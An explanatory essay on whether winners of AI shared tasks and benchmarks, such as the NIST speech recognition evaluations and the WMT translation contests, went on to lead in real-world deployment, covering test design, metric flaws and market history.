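# Do the winners of AI competitions go on to lead in real-world use?

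## What shared tasks are and what it would mean for them to predict leadership

A shared task is a contest in which all entrants attempt the same problem and the organisers score them by the same rules on the same test data. AI researchers have used such contests since the 1980s to find out which systems best recognise speech, translate text or label photographs. A benchmark also has a fixed test and scoring rule, but anyone can run it at any time. Both usually produce a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by score.

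People outside research tend to read the rankings as forecasts. A buyer who sees a company win may expect its product to be the best in use, and a government may conclude that the company, or the country it works in, is ahead. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, observes that scores shape such decisions, though hardly anyone has checked that the tests measure the abilities they are named after. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) criticizes developers for rarely comparing scores with what happens once a system is in use. Some of the contests are now old enough for that comparison.

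### How a shared task works

Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* records nearly every choice behind a speech recognition test that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, sponsored in June 1988. Pallett worked at the National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later that year.

Entrants build their systems from examples called training data. For the 1988 test, researchers agreed on a standard training set of recordings from 72 speakers. Speech is easier to recognise when a system has been trained on the same person's voice, and the researchers had noticed that 8 of the 12 test speakers also appeared in recordings the laboratories already had. They therefore kept all the test speakers out of the training set.

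The organisers then choose a hidden test set, whose answers entrants cannot see before scoring. Pallett's bureau picked 300 sentences that no earlier test had used, 25 from each speaker, and held further recordings back for later rounds. Without that secrecy, a system could score well by repeating answers it had already seen. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than a decade of contests on Kaggle, Google's competition platform, to show that leaks are hard to prevent. In one contest, entrants had to spot artificial "alien" signals in radio telescope data. The organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels and left the timestamps on, so entrants could predict the answers from the file dates.

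A metric turns each system's output into a number. In speech recognition the usual one is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D is the number of missing words, I is the number of added words, and N is the number of words spoken. If a speaker says eight words and the system gets one wrong, drops one and adds one, the rate is 3/8, or 37.5%.

Even counting word errors requires rules. One laboratory's system wrote "San Diego" as two words where the reference transcript had one, so the organisers imposed a common list of 991 entries. They also didn't penalise systems for confusing words that sound alike, but only in runs without a grammar to help choose between them. The scoring software had a known bias, because it chose the alignment between the output and the reference with the lowest total penalty, which sometimes matched words by accident.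 In a simulation of a very poor recogniser whose true rate of added words was 100%, the speech researcher Melvyn Hunt found that this method reported 73.2%. For a good recogniser the two rates were nearly the same, at 2.54% and 2.46%.

In 1988 the laboratories then ran the test sentences through their own systems, scored the output with the bureau's software and submitted the results for every speaker. Platforms now do much of this work. *Industry competitions*, by Culliton, Tu and colleagues, describes automatic scoring that feeds a live leaderboard.

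Ranking, the last step, discards information. Pallett's rules required laboratories to report processing time as well as errors. In live demonstrations the year before, systems had taken about ten times as long to respond as the speaker had taken to talk. A ranking by word error rate would put such a system above a faster one that made slightly more mistakes, even if someone dictating a letter would prefer the faster one.

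### Where the practice came from

Researchers were sharing test data before the contests began. Around 1960, several American laboratories had methods for reading handwritten characters by computer, but each had tested its method only on its own samples. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, describe how two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then transferred the 1,800 characters to punch cards. Bledsoe and Browning had published a method with a reported accuracy of 78.4%. When Highleyman and Kamentsky reproduced the method and tested it on their cards, its accuracy was 19.6%.

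Highleyman offered to mail the data to anyone who would pay for copying and shipping. Bledsoe repeated the method on it, training on the characters of 40 writers and testing on those of the other ten. This is probably the first documented split between training and test data. Highleyman thought a proper standard should be "more complete than this data of mine", but laboratories used the cards as a standard anyway.

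Shared tasks became an institution because of a funding problem. In the 1960s DARPA gave AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. The results were disappointing, John Pierce of Bell Labs accused the field of selling itself with glamour and deceit, and funding for speech and language research stopped. When Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restarted it in the mid-1980s, the new programme used what is now called the common task framework. The sponsor defines a task and a measure of success, everyone works from shared data, and a neutral body, in this case NIST, tests the results on data the entrants have not seen. In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, Church (2017) judges that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

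DARPA's researchers discussed the first tests in autumn 1986 and held them in March 1987. NIST was responsible for coordinating the shared speech and language data and for designing and analysing the tests. Pallett's *NIST-ARPA Interagency Agreement* later set out these duties as formal goals. According to *Information Technology Measurement and Testing Activities at NIST*, the first speech collections went out on magnetic tapes that were often unreadable, and NIST tried video cassettes before settling on CD-ROMs.

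DARPA introduced the method to guard against fraud, and it turned out to be a very good way of spreading technical knowledge, according to a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011). Orr and Kang quote a complaint that the regime was like "being in first grade again", with constant instructions and tests. But laboratories came to evaluate their own systems as often as every hour, and some joined the tests without any DARPA money.

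Companies that sponsor contests have other aims. Culliton and colleagues list better solutions to a business problem, finding people to hire, and a benchmark that reflects well on the host. They also warn against hiring based on a single contest, since a tiny fraction of a point can separate first place from thousandth.

The sponsors had good reasons for their contests, but they weren't trying to forecast who would lead a market. DARPA needed to know whether its grants were producing progress, and a contest can show this even if every entrant later goes out of business.

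### Three things a win might predict

Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score forecasts a later outcome outside the test. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) measures it as the correlation between systems' ranks on the test and their ranks on data from outside it. A contest's predictive validity depends on which outcome is being predicted, and a win could plausibly predict at least three.

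**Field capability** is how well a system does the real task under the conditions in which people use it. This is the nearest of the three to what a contest measures, and it is still some distance away. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the general problem as M(F) ∧ A → I: the measured performance M of a set of models F supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. The assumptions pile up as the inference grows:

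| To get from | to | one has to assume that |
|---|---|---|
| the score on the test items | the expected score on new items of the same kind | the model has not met the test data, and the sample is fair and large enough |
| the expected score on one test | scores on related tests | performance holds up when the data or the metric changes |
| scores on a family of tests | ability at the task in general | the tests and their metrics represent the task properly |
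| ability at the task | usefulness in an application | the metric reflects what mistakes cost the user |

Weather forecasting shows how a system can pass the earlier rows but not the last. GraphCast, a neural network, beat the leading operational physics-based forecast on several measures of a benchmark called WeatherBench. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the benchmark well designed. But its standard metrics penalize missed storms too lightly, and GraphCast tends to handle uncertainty in longer forecasts by predicting smooth, blurry weather. This is a problem for an energy company that needs storm warnings to plan backup power.

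The evidence on the second row is more encouraging, at least for rankings. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet image recognition test from scratch, models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* concludes that rankings hold across datasets, even though absolute scores don't. It adds that this is less reassuring for language models, because they train on so much of the internet that nobody knows how much each one's training has prepared it for the test.

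**Deployment leadership** is having the most widely used or most relied-on system in a field, by users, revenue or volume of work done. A laboratory can have the most capable system but few customers because it charges too much, has no sales force or never meant to sell anything. Even a contest's sponsor may not use the winning entry, as happened after Netflix paid a million dollars for a better film recommender. Culliton and colleagues report that General Electric improved its predictions of flight arrivals by 40% through a Kaggle contest in 2012. That is real use, but it doesn't make the winning team a leader in aviation software.

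The third possibility is that the **winner's method spreads**. Dropout and batch normalisation, two techniques for training neural networks, caught on because they raised ImageNet scores, and anyone could adopt them without paying their inventors. Every product in a field can come to use a method even if the organisation that first won with it has no product of its own.

Field capability, deployment leadership and the spread of a method each need their own evidence, because sales figures are poor evidence of accuracy and citations are poor evidence of sales. Testing field capability requires trials under working conditions, or at least on data similar to what the system would handle at work. Deployment leadership can be measured by counting users, sales or jobs done, and the spread of a method by checking what later systems contain.

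### A rule for coding each case

Comparing contests as different as speech recognition and cybersecurity takes a fixed rule, or the answer will drift towards whichever story is best known. The rule here asks who won the contest and who held deployment leadership within about five years. It then assigns one of four outcomes:

1. The winning organisation led.
2. The winner's people or method led elsewhere, in another organisation's system.
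3. Another entrant led.
4. The leader had not entered.

A case can fit two of these outcomes. If a losing entrant adopts the winner's method and comes to dominate the market, both the second and the third apply. Such a case is counted under the earlier outcome on the list, because the contest did identify something that mattered. This rule favours contests, which is a reason to total the second outcome separately from the first, since the winning organisation itself did not come to lead.

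Five years is a judgement call. It gives a research group time to turn a prototype into a product, and after that a company's success probably depends more on later decisions than on an old result. Contests from the last few years can have only a provisional code. Contests with several tracks or yearly rounds produce several winners. All of them count, so the first outcome is easier to reach in a field with many winners.

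### Why counting winners is not enough

Suppose someone reports that one winner in eight went on to lead its field. Whether that is impressive depends on how everyone else did. Take twenty invented fields, each with one eventual leader. Eight organisations entered the contests in each field, and two of the eight won at least once. That makes 40 winners and 120 entrants that never won. Here are two ways the following years might have gone:

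| | Organisations | Led, scenario A | Led, scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won at least once | 40 | 5 (12.5%) | 5 (12.5%) |
| Entered, never won | 120 | 3 (2.5%) | 15 (12.5%) |
| Never entered | not counted | 12 | 0 |
| Share of the 20 leaders that had ever won | | 25% | 25% |

In both scenarios, one winner in eight went on to lead. In scenario A, that was five times the rate among losing entrants, so winning helped predict leadership. In scenario B, losing entrants led at the same rate as winners, so the results were no help in choosing among the entrants.

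An investor looking at a particular winner wants to know how often winners lead, but a government trying to list every organisation that might lead needs the bottom row, which shows how many leaders had ever won. In both scenarios, a list of past winners would have missed three quarters of the leaders. In scenario A, even a list of all the entrants would have missed 12 of the 20.

The comparison with losing entrants also has a weakness, because many of them were never going to lead in real-world use. Student teams and university groups enter contests to learn or to publish. If 80 of the 120 losers in scenario A were such groups, the rate among the other losers would be 3 in 40, or 7.5%, and winners would be less than twice as likely to lead as those losers, rather than five times as likely.

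Size is a harder problem, because money and good engineers may explain both why a large company wins a contest and why it later leads. The result would then add little to what could be predicted from the company's resources. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of tests of common sense, distinguishes criterion validity, which is whether differences in score go with differences in an outside result, from incremental validity, which is whether the scores add anything to what more general indicators already show. Testing the incremental validity of contests would mean comparing winners with losing entrants of similar size and means. Few such pairs exist, and with only seven fields to count, reclassifying one changes the share in any category by 14 percentage points.

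## Speech recognition: the NIST evaluations and the products that followed

DARPA and NIST tested speech recognisers for more than twenty years, moving to harder kinds of speech as the systems improved. The entrants included IBM and Dragon Systems, which opened the mass market for dictation software in 1997. Neither had won the main dictation tests in the years before that.

The leading systems shared a statistical design that IBM researchers had pioneered in the 1970s. Given a recording Y, such a system looks for the word sequence W with the highest value of

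P(Y | W) × P(W)

The acoustic model gives P(Y | W), the probability of those sounds if the speaker said W. The language model gives P(W), the probability that anyone would say W. A bigram language model predicts each word from the one before it, and a trigram model from the two before it. A good language model can make up for a mediocre acoustic model, so NIST often required every entrant to do at least one run with the same language model.

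### From scripted sentences to newspaper text

The June 1988 test was part of the first task, Resource Management, which used a fixed set of 2,800 sentences and the shared vocabulary of 991 words. Systems could use a grammar listing which words can follow each word, which reduced the options for the next word to the equivalent of about 60. The research company BBN and Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) took the first tests in 1987. BBN's system had to learn each speaker's voice beforehand, while CMU's was meant to work for anyone.

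For the October 1987 test, the organisers reused 40 sentences from March to show progress, and they chose ones that BBN's system had got wrong. Pallett conceded that this made the systems look less accurate than a random sample would have, and nobody completed the analysis of progress. BBN reported that its BYBLOS system had reached the highest accuracy to date on the 1,000-word test. *On speaker-independent, speaker-dependent, and speaker-adaptive speech recognition* (Huang and Lee, 1993) reports reducing the error rate of CMU's SPHINX system to 4.3% without training it on the speaker's voice.

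The Wall Street Journal task was much closer to a product. People read newspaper text aloud, and the systems needed vocabularies of 5,000 to more than 20,000 words. *Benchmark Tests for the DARPA Spoken Language Program* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1993) reports that six organisations ran the 5,000-word test with the common bigram model in November 1992. CMU's error rate of 6.9% was significantly lower than those of the other five, which ranged up to 15.0%. With a 20,000-word vocabulary, CMU again had the lowest error rate under the common conditions, 15.2%, but its lead over BBN was very small.

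All of those speakers wore a close-talking microphone. CMU and the research institute SRI International also reported 5,000-word results for other microphones, with error rates from 17.7% to 38.9%. The other microphones in the test material included two common devices, a speakerphone and a telephone handset.

Some laboratories consistently declined to report results of this kind. DARPA's managers worried that nobody was probing how fragile the systems were, so they had NIST run a "stress test" in December 1992. Contractors had to freeze their systems before they knew what sort of speech to expect. NIST then sent them 320 recordings that mixed read sentences, spontaneous dictation and different microphones. LIMSI, a French government laboratory that had volunteered for the main test, declined to take part. The samples were too small to distinguish many of the systems. NIST kept the results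 out of the official tables, so the official ranking covered only the conditions that entrants had prepared for.

NIST built some of this variety into the 1993 round. *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues) describes a "hub and spoke" design, in which every entrant had to take one of two core tests and could add optional ones on noise, unfamiliar microphones or non-native speakers. One optional test used recordings from a room where conveyor belts sorted packages. Nine organisations entered the main core test, but the optional tests typically drew one to three each.

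LIMSI came first on the main test in 1993, though its lead over Cambridge University was not statistically significant. Cambridge had entered with HTK (Hidden Markov Model Toolkit), and Woodland, Odell and colleagues (1994) report that it had the lowest error rate under three other core conditions. The main test had only ten speakers. Three of them spoke at 165 to 175 words a minute, compared with 115 to 145 for the rest, and the systems generally had unusually high error rates on those three. Ten different speakers could easily have changed the order at the top.

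Cambridge did better still in 1994. Cambridge University Engineering Department's *The US ARPA Speech Recognition Evaluations* puts HTK's error rate at 7% on a task with an unrestricted vocabulary, ahead of 14 other systems, including those of IBM, AT&T, Dragon and BBN. *The 1994 HTK Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition System* (Woodland, Leggetter and colleagues, 1995) reports that HTK came first in both the tightly controlled comparison and the freer one, so its advantage can't have come only from better training data.

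### A test of usefulness that stayed experimental

During the same years, DARPA ran a second contest in which systems had to answer spoken questions about air travel. In the 1992 round, BBN's system made the fewest word errors, with a 4.3% word error rate on answerable questions, and CMU's was best at interpreting the questions from text. The best system in 1993 still failed on 13.2% of the answerable spoken questions.

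The developers wanted a measure that would correlate with how well the technology performed in applications, and several of them tried one in late 1992. They timed people completing a task with each system, had judges check the answers, and asked the users whether they were satisfied. This was a much closer measure of performance in real use than word error rate is, but the trial was not part of the official results.

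In the air travel contest, volunteers generally made more errors than the laboratories with DARPA contracts, and Pallett and colleagues thought the volunteers had probably put in less effort. AT&T Bell Laboratories was among the volunteers, so a poor result didn't necessarily mean that an organisation was weak or short of resources.

### Dictation software goes on sale

In April 1997 Dragon unveiled NaturallySpeaking, which Speech Technology's *Dragon Slays Robot* calls the first general-purpose program with a large vocabulary that didn't require users to pause between words. According to the magazine's *The Next Level For Speech*, Dragon charged $695, IBM released ViaVoice at $199 within months, and the price war that followed brought dictation software below $100. The article cites estimates that the companies were selling tens of thousands of copies a month and that IBM had overtaken Dragon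 by the end of the year.

This would have been hard to predict from Dragon's test results. Its 1992 system made significantly more errors than CMU's, and its 1994 system was among the 14 that lost to Cambridge. But a dictation program, unlike a system in a speaker-independent test, can learn its owner's voice. A few minutes of training on one speaker could bring a good laboratory system's error rate well below 5%. Once several companies could manage that, buyers probably cared less about the differences that had decided the contests than about price.

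IBM had also studied things the contests didn't score. Its researchers found that people almost always prefer to finish dictating before fixing mistakes. Before ViaVoice, the company had sold MedSpeak, a dictation program for radiologists. Hospital staff helped design it, and IBM processed more than a million radiology reports to build the language model. With MedSpeak, a radiologist could dictate, correct and sign a report in one sitting, instead of sending out a tape for typing and waiting days for it to come back.

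It is harder to tell whether Cambridge's method led through other companies' products. Cambridge University Engineering Department says that HTK showed desktop dictation was possible, and that companies like Dragon and IBM then turned the ideas in such research systems into products. The first claim is plausible, but the second would need evidence of what was inside the products, and IBM had been working on statistical speech recognition since 1972, well before HTK existed. Showing competitors that dictation was possible would be a real contribution, but a smaller one than supplying the method. Dictation best fits the third outcome, in which another entrant led.

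IBM had only recently taken the lead when the magazine reported it. Dragon soon lost its independence, through events that error rates could not have predicted. Live Science's *Speech Recognition Software Finally Works* says that the Belgian company Lernout & Hauspie bought the struggling Dragon for stock in 2000. A few months later, investigators exposed Lernout & Hauspie's sales growth as fake, and the company collapsed. ScanSoft, which had until then developed digital imaging software, bought NaturallySpeaking at the bankruptcy auction in late 2001. According to eWeek, ScanSoft paid $39.5 million in stock and cash for a package that also included a speech synthesiser and recognisers for use in cars. ScanSoft later renamed itself Nuance.

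### What became of HTK

HTK spread widely, though mostly among researchers. Cambridge University Engineering Department's *HTK History* dates the first version to 1989, when Steve Young developed it for the university's own research. The university later sold licences at £450 to academic sites and £950 to companies. Entropic, an American maker of speech software, took over distribution in 1993 and raised the price significantly. In 1995 Entropic set up a joint company with the university, with Young and his colleague Phil Woodland as technical directors.

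Entropic then turned from research tools to voice access for websites, and Microsoft bought it in November 1999. Microsoft (1999) expected most of Entropic's engineers to move to its headquarters in Redmond or stay in Cambridge. The purchase gave Microsoft experienced people as well as software. The company had less use for HTK as a product and licensed the toolkit back to the university. Microsoft (2000) announced that developers could download it for free.

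By then hundreds of sites had used HTK, but they could not rerun the winning systems with it. According to Cambridge University Engineering Department's *CUED HTK Large Vocabulary Recognition Systems*, the main thing missing was a decoder that could handle large vocabularies. A decoder is the component that searches for the best word sequence. The university added one in version 3.4, under a stricter licence than the rest of the code. Other laboratories had meanwhile received the general tools and many of the techniques, an example of a method spreading without its inventors leading a market.

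### Broadcast News and telephone calls

After dictation, NIST tested systems on speech that wasn't meant for computers. In the Broadcast News tests, which ran from 1996 to 1999, systems had to transcribe radio and television. NIST's *1999 Broadcast News Recognition Evaluation* lists difficulties including spontaneous speech, non-native speakers and background noise.

Cambridge's HTK system had the lowest error rate in both of the first two years, with 27% in 1996 and 16% in 1997, when it finished significantly ahead of IBM. Ellis (1998) points out that the 1997 recordings were easier, and that the best 1997 system had a 22% error rate on the 1996 recordings. More than half of the drop therefore came from the change of test.

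*1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest error rate that year was 13.5%, in a contest with no limit on computing time. NIST also held a contest for systems that took less than ten times the length of the recording, and the best of those had an error rate of 16.1%. Cambridge's full system took 300 times the length of the audio, so a single machine would have needed more than five weeks to process the test's three hours of news. The ranking of the unlimited systems would have been irrelevant to anyone who wanted subtitles for a live programme.

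Telephone conversations were harder again. The main collection, Switchboard, consists of calls between two people, and NIST later added a second set called CallHome. The best system in the first full test, in April 1995, got 43% of the words wrong. ISIP, a speech research group at Mississippi State University, published the results for autumn 1997, and NIST (2000) those for March 2000:

| Entrant | Word error rate, autumn 1997 | Word error rate, March 2000 |
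|---|---|---|
| BBN | 44.9% | 29.1% |
| CMU | 45.1% | – |
| Cambridge | 48.7% | 25.4% |
| Dragon | 48.9% | 30.0% (with its 1998 system) |
| Boston University | 50.1% | – |
| SRI | 50.2% | 30.2% |
| AT&T | – | 29.0% |
| Mississippi State | – | 49.1% |

The two columns come from different recordings, so the fall in error rates isn't a pure measure of progress. The order within each column is more informative. BBN won in 1997 by 0.2 points, but on the Switchboard calls alone CMU had a lower error rate, 35.1% to BBN's 35.5%. Cambridge went from third to a clear first in less than three years.

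Dragon was already selling NaturallySpeaking when it finished fourth of six in the 1997 test. In the 2000 test, its 1998 system scored within a point of new systems from BBN and AT&T. Dragon was evidently a competent laboratory that happened not to win. A buyer who considered only the winner would have missed it, but could have kept it on the list by using the results just to rule out the weakest entrants.

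In 2000, even the winning system, Cambridge's, was far from producing a usable transcript. It made at least one mistake in 65% of the utterances. When NIST merged the output of several entrants, the word error rate fell only from 25.4% to 25.1%.

Cambridge won the telephone test again in 2002, with an error rate of 23.9%. DARPA was by then paying for a large new programme, and error rates kept falling. On the 2003 test recordings, that year's most accurate system had an error rate of 20.4%. A 2004 system, whose builders had about ten times as much training data, reduced it to 16.1%. BBN kept working for DARPA and began working with its former rival LIMSI. Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues (2005) report that the joint system reached 13.5% on the programme's own progress test, though processing the calls took 18 times as long as the calls lasted.

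According to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, the tests next moved to recordings of meetings, which were the only subject of the English tests from 2005 to 2009. NIST later began a series on speech in some of the most difficult acoustic conditions, with a pilot in 2017.

Google, Apple and Amazon eventually became major suppliers of speech recognition through their voice assistants. None of the three appears among the entrants in the 1992 dictation test or the telephone tests of 1997 and 2000. Their success came too late to count as a failed forecast under the five-year rule, but the lists of entrants would still have been a poor guide to which companies would later put speech recognition into people's phones and homes.

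### Accuracy outside the tests

Researchers at the competing laboratories knew that their systems did worse on unfamiliar speech. IBM assembled a test from voicemail messages, two-person conversations and meetings as part of a project named Superhuman speech recognition, after its goal. *Toward domain-independent conversational speech recognition* (Kingsbury, Mangu and colleagues, 2003) reports that IBM's 2002 system had an error rate of 32.0% on this test, even though it combined several recognisers and adapted to the speakers.

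Zweig, in *Evolution of the Performance of Automatic Speech Recognition Algorithms*, tested recognisers on voicemail and Switchboard and concluded that they were brittle when the type of speech changed. Voicemail and Switchboard are both conversational telephone speech, so each presumably differs more from speech in a noisy kitchen than from the other.

The problem persisted as recognisers improved. In *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?*, Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021), a group at Google, wrote that some state-of-the-art systems with impressive benchmark results struggle to generalise across uses. People were by then using speech recognition for more and more purposes. The admission carries some weight because Google had strong commercial reasons to know how its recognisers performed in use.

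Some systems eventually matched human transcribers' word error rates on particular test sets, but this result depended partly on what was scored. Speech tests usually compare the words as spoken, without capitals, punctuation or numerals, while most people want text they can read. KDnuggets' *The Evolution of Speech Recognition Metrics* (2022) reports that the systems fell behind people again on the same test sets when the scoring covered the written form. KDnuggets is a trade site and a weaker source than the NIST papers, but its worked example is easy to check.

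A user says "wake me up at eight twenty five a m", and the system transcribes this as "wake me pat eight thirty five a m". Scoring the result as speech gives three errors in nine words, or 33.3%. Scoring it as written text, which treats "8:25" as one item and the full stop as another, gives three errors in seven items, or 42.9%. Both methods count the wrong time and the missing "at" as one error each, although only the wrong time would set the alarm ten minutes late.

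## Machine translation: NIST, WMT and the services people use

Machine translation, unlike dictation, fits the first outcome, in which the winning organisation went on to lead. In NIST's 2005 translation tests, Google had the highest scores for both Arabic to English and Chinese to English. In April 2006 the company launched its own statistical translation service, starting with Arabic. Until then its free translator had used software from Systran, which relied on hand-written rules. Google Translate became the service most people think of first.

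People may have learned little from Google's win that they couldn't have guessed. Statistical translation grew out of speech recognition and, like it, relied on a language model, which improves with more text. Google had more text and more computers than almost any rival, and its search engine could put a free translator in front of a huge audience.

### How contests score a translation

Two good translations of a sentence can have few words in common, so organisers can't simply count wrong words as they do in speech recognition. NIST used a metric called BLEU, which compares the output with translations by people:

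BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

Here p1 is the share of single words in the output that also appear in the human reference, p2 is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to p4 for four-word sequences. BP is a penalty for output shorter than the reference.

If the reference is "the minister denied the report on Monday" and a system writes "confirmed" instead of "denied", its translation still matches 6 of 7 single words, 4 of 6 pairs, 2 of 5 triples and 1 of 4 four-word sequences. Its BLEU score is 0.49, although the meaning is reversed. "On Monday the minister rejected the story" is a reasonable translation, but it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so it scores 0. Organisers calculate BLEU over a whole test set, where some of these scoring errors average out.

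WMT, the main annual translation contest, began as a workshop in 2006 and became a conference in 2016. To build a test, the organisers look for recent texts that systems are unlikely to have trained on, and people translate them to provide references (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The English texts in 2025 included opinion pieces from February, conversations from the social network Mastodon and clips from YouTube. The literary part was two chapters of one amateur story. Literary texts were the easiest to translate, but for English that finding depends on a single author's style.

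For news, speech and social media, the organisers used a model to predict which documents would be difficult and kept those it rated hardest. This helps tell strong systems apart but makes the test less like the ordinary emails and web pages that people want translated.

WMT evaluates translations with both automatic metrics and human annotators. Many of the newer metrics, such as COMET and MetricX, are neural networks trained on earlier human judgments. Some of them don't need a reference translation, so they are useful for choosing between translations of a new text. The human annotators usually follow a procedure called Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which they mark each error, grade it as minor or major, and give the passage a score from 0 to 100.

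Human scores for the same translation vary widely. For *Hy-MT3*, a report on its translation models, Tencent had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations from 0 to 100. The ten scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of almost 16 points. WMT therefore groups systems into clusters when the scores can't reliably separate them, and several systems can share first place. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) examines a sample in which WMT's human scores put seven of eight systems in the same cluster. A new annotation procedure split the eight systems into seven clusters, but the rankings were inconsistent between procedures. A win at WMT therefore doesn't always show that a system translated better than its competitors.

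### The winners and the services

WMT changes its tests, so the winners in any one language pair are hard to follow over the years. English to German, for example, had human judging in 2016 and 2019, only automatic scoring in 2025, and human judging again in 2026. The table below gives results for that pair in the earlier years and across several pairs in the later ones.

| Year | Test | Leading machine systems | What the public could use from them |
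|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | English to German | University of Edinburgh's neural system | No mass-market service |
| 2019 | English to German | Facebook | Translated posts on Facebook |
| 2024 | 11 language pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Unbabel's Tower | A general chatbot; a translation service for businesses |
| 2025 | Several pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A general chatbot |
| 2026 | 16 language pairs | Gemini 3.1 Pro and several close rivals | A general chatbot; at least one openly released model |

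Google Translate was available throughout this period. DeepL, a German company, launched its translator in 2017, and from late 2022 people could also use general chatbots to translate. Edinburgh never had a comparable service, although its technique for splitting rare words into smaller pieces became standard in language models.

Human translators haven't always won these contests. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the human reference translations reached the winning cluster in seven of 11 language pairs. In 2025 they did so in six of 15. These results don't show that machines had overtaken the best translators, because some of the human translations may have been hurried.

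### What the name ONLINE-B hides

WMT's rankings include some systems that participants did not submit. In 2025 participants submitted 36 of the 60 systems, and the organisers collected the other 24 from language models and popular online translation services. The rankings have traditionally listed the online services under names such as ONLINE-B, without identifying the company.

This makes it hard to test whether winners go on to lead the market. If ONLINE-B finishes first, a reader of the official table can't tell whether the company behind it has a large or small market share. A later market leader might have won several times without credit, or lost to university teams every year.

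These companies also did not prepare for the contest, as entrants can. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's developers built their entry, Lumen, by choosing training texts to match WMT's subjects and language directions and creating exercises for the four kinds of instruction that the 2026 contest would include. For an online service, the organisers take whatever translations it returns. Comparing an entry like Lumen with an online service therefore partly means comparing a system tuned for the test with a product for general use.

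Dranch (2025), who co-wrote the 2025 findings, names some of the services in a presentation of the results, *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, and reports that Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below large language models on every task. Google therefore made both the winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one of the services that lost to it. Someone who heard that Google had won and then opened Google Translate could have been using a much weaker system.

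Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, also name the services they tested. They work for Cohere, an AI company, and compare its new translation model with 15 other set-ups on two tests. A language model judged the translations on the 2026 WMT test, and a metric called xCOMET scored those on an expanded version of the 2024 test. Some of the results are as follows:

| System | Language-model judge, 2026 test | xCOMET, expanded 2024 test |
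|---|---|---|
| North Small Translate | 83.6 | 80.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 81.6 | 78.3 |
| DeepL NextGen | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.5 | 79.2 |
| Google Translate | 68.2 | 80.8 |

xCOMET ranked DeepL first and Google Translate third, while the language-model judge ranked them fifth and fourteenth. Cohere had an interest in the result, and the paper discloses that its lead author also helps to organise WMT. But the judge's ranking is probably closer to how people would rank the systems. When Cohere tested both methods on 24,000 translations with human labels, the judge agreed with people on about 51% of comparisons and xCOMET on 45%.

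The tests also differ. Systems in the 2026 contest had to follow instructions on tone and terminology and preserve formats such as HTML and JSON. WMT (2026) warned entrants that ignoring an instruction would count as a translation error. A conventional translation service may have no way to take such instructions. In Cohere's separate test of structured text, Google Translate scored 48.8 and North Small Translate scored 93.7. A traveller translating a menu wouldn't notice that weakness, though a company translating its website might.

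### First by the metrics, lower with the judges

Automatic and human rankings can diverge widely, as they did in the 2025 contest. In August the organisers shared a preliminary ranking, based only on automatic metrics, that put Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT first in every language pair but one. Human annotators rated it considerably below the best systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in the human evaluation, beating the other models in 14 language pairs.

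Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best entry in the track for smaller, openly released models, and it reached that track's winning cluster in ten language pairs. But a buyer who chose a translation system based on the August ranking would have picked the wrong one for nearly every language.

The organisers had seen the danger. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that the scores might favour systems that generate several translations and use a quality metric to choose between them. The advantage is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that a metric's score M for each candidate translation is

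M = Q + E

where Q is the real quality and E is the metric's error. A system that submits the candidate with the highest M is selecting partly for good translations and partly for errors in its favour. If Q and E are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_Q² and σ_E², then

gain in real quality / gain in metric score = σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²)

If quality and the metric's error both have a standard deviation of 2 points, choosing the highest-scoring of eight candidates raises the metric's score by about 4 points on average, but real quality by only 2. If the error's standard deviation is 4 points, the score rises by 6.4 points and quality by 1.3. A rival that submits its first attempt gets neither gain, so it can lose on the metric even if its translations are better. Using a different metric for the final ranking doesn't fully solve the problem, because related metrics tend to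 have similar errors.

The errors are large when all the candidate translations are good. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested whether automatic methods could pick the translation that human annotators had scored highest from groups of eight in the 2025 contest. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The conventional metrics were right 11% to 18% of the time. Language models that compared translations in pairs did better, with the strongest right about 20% of the time for Chinese and 36% for Russian. These models also have biases. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, often changed its choice when the researchers swapped the order of the two translations.

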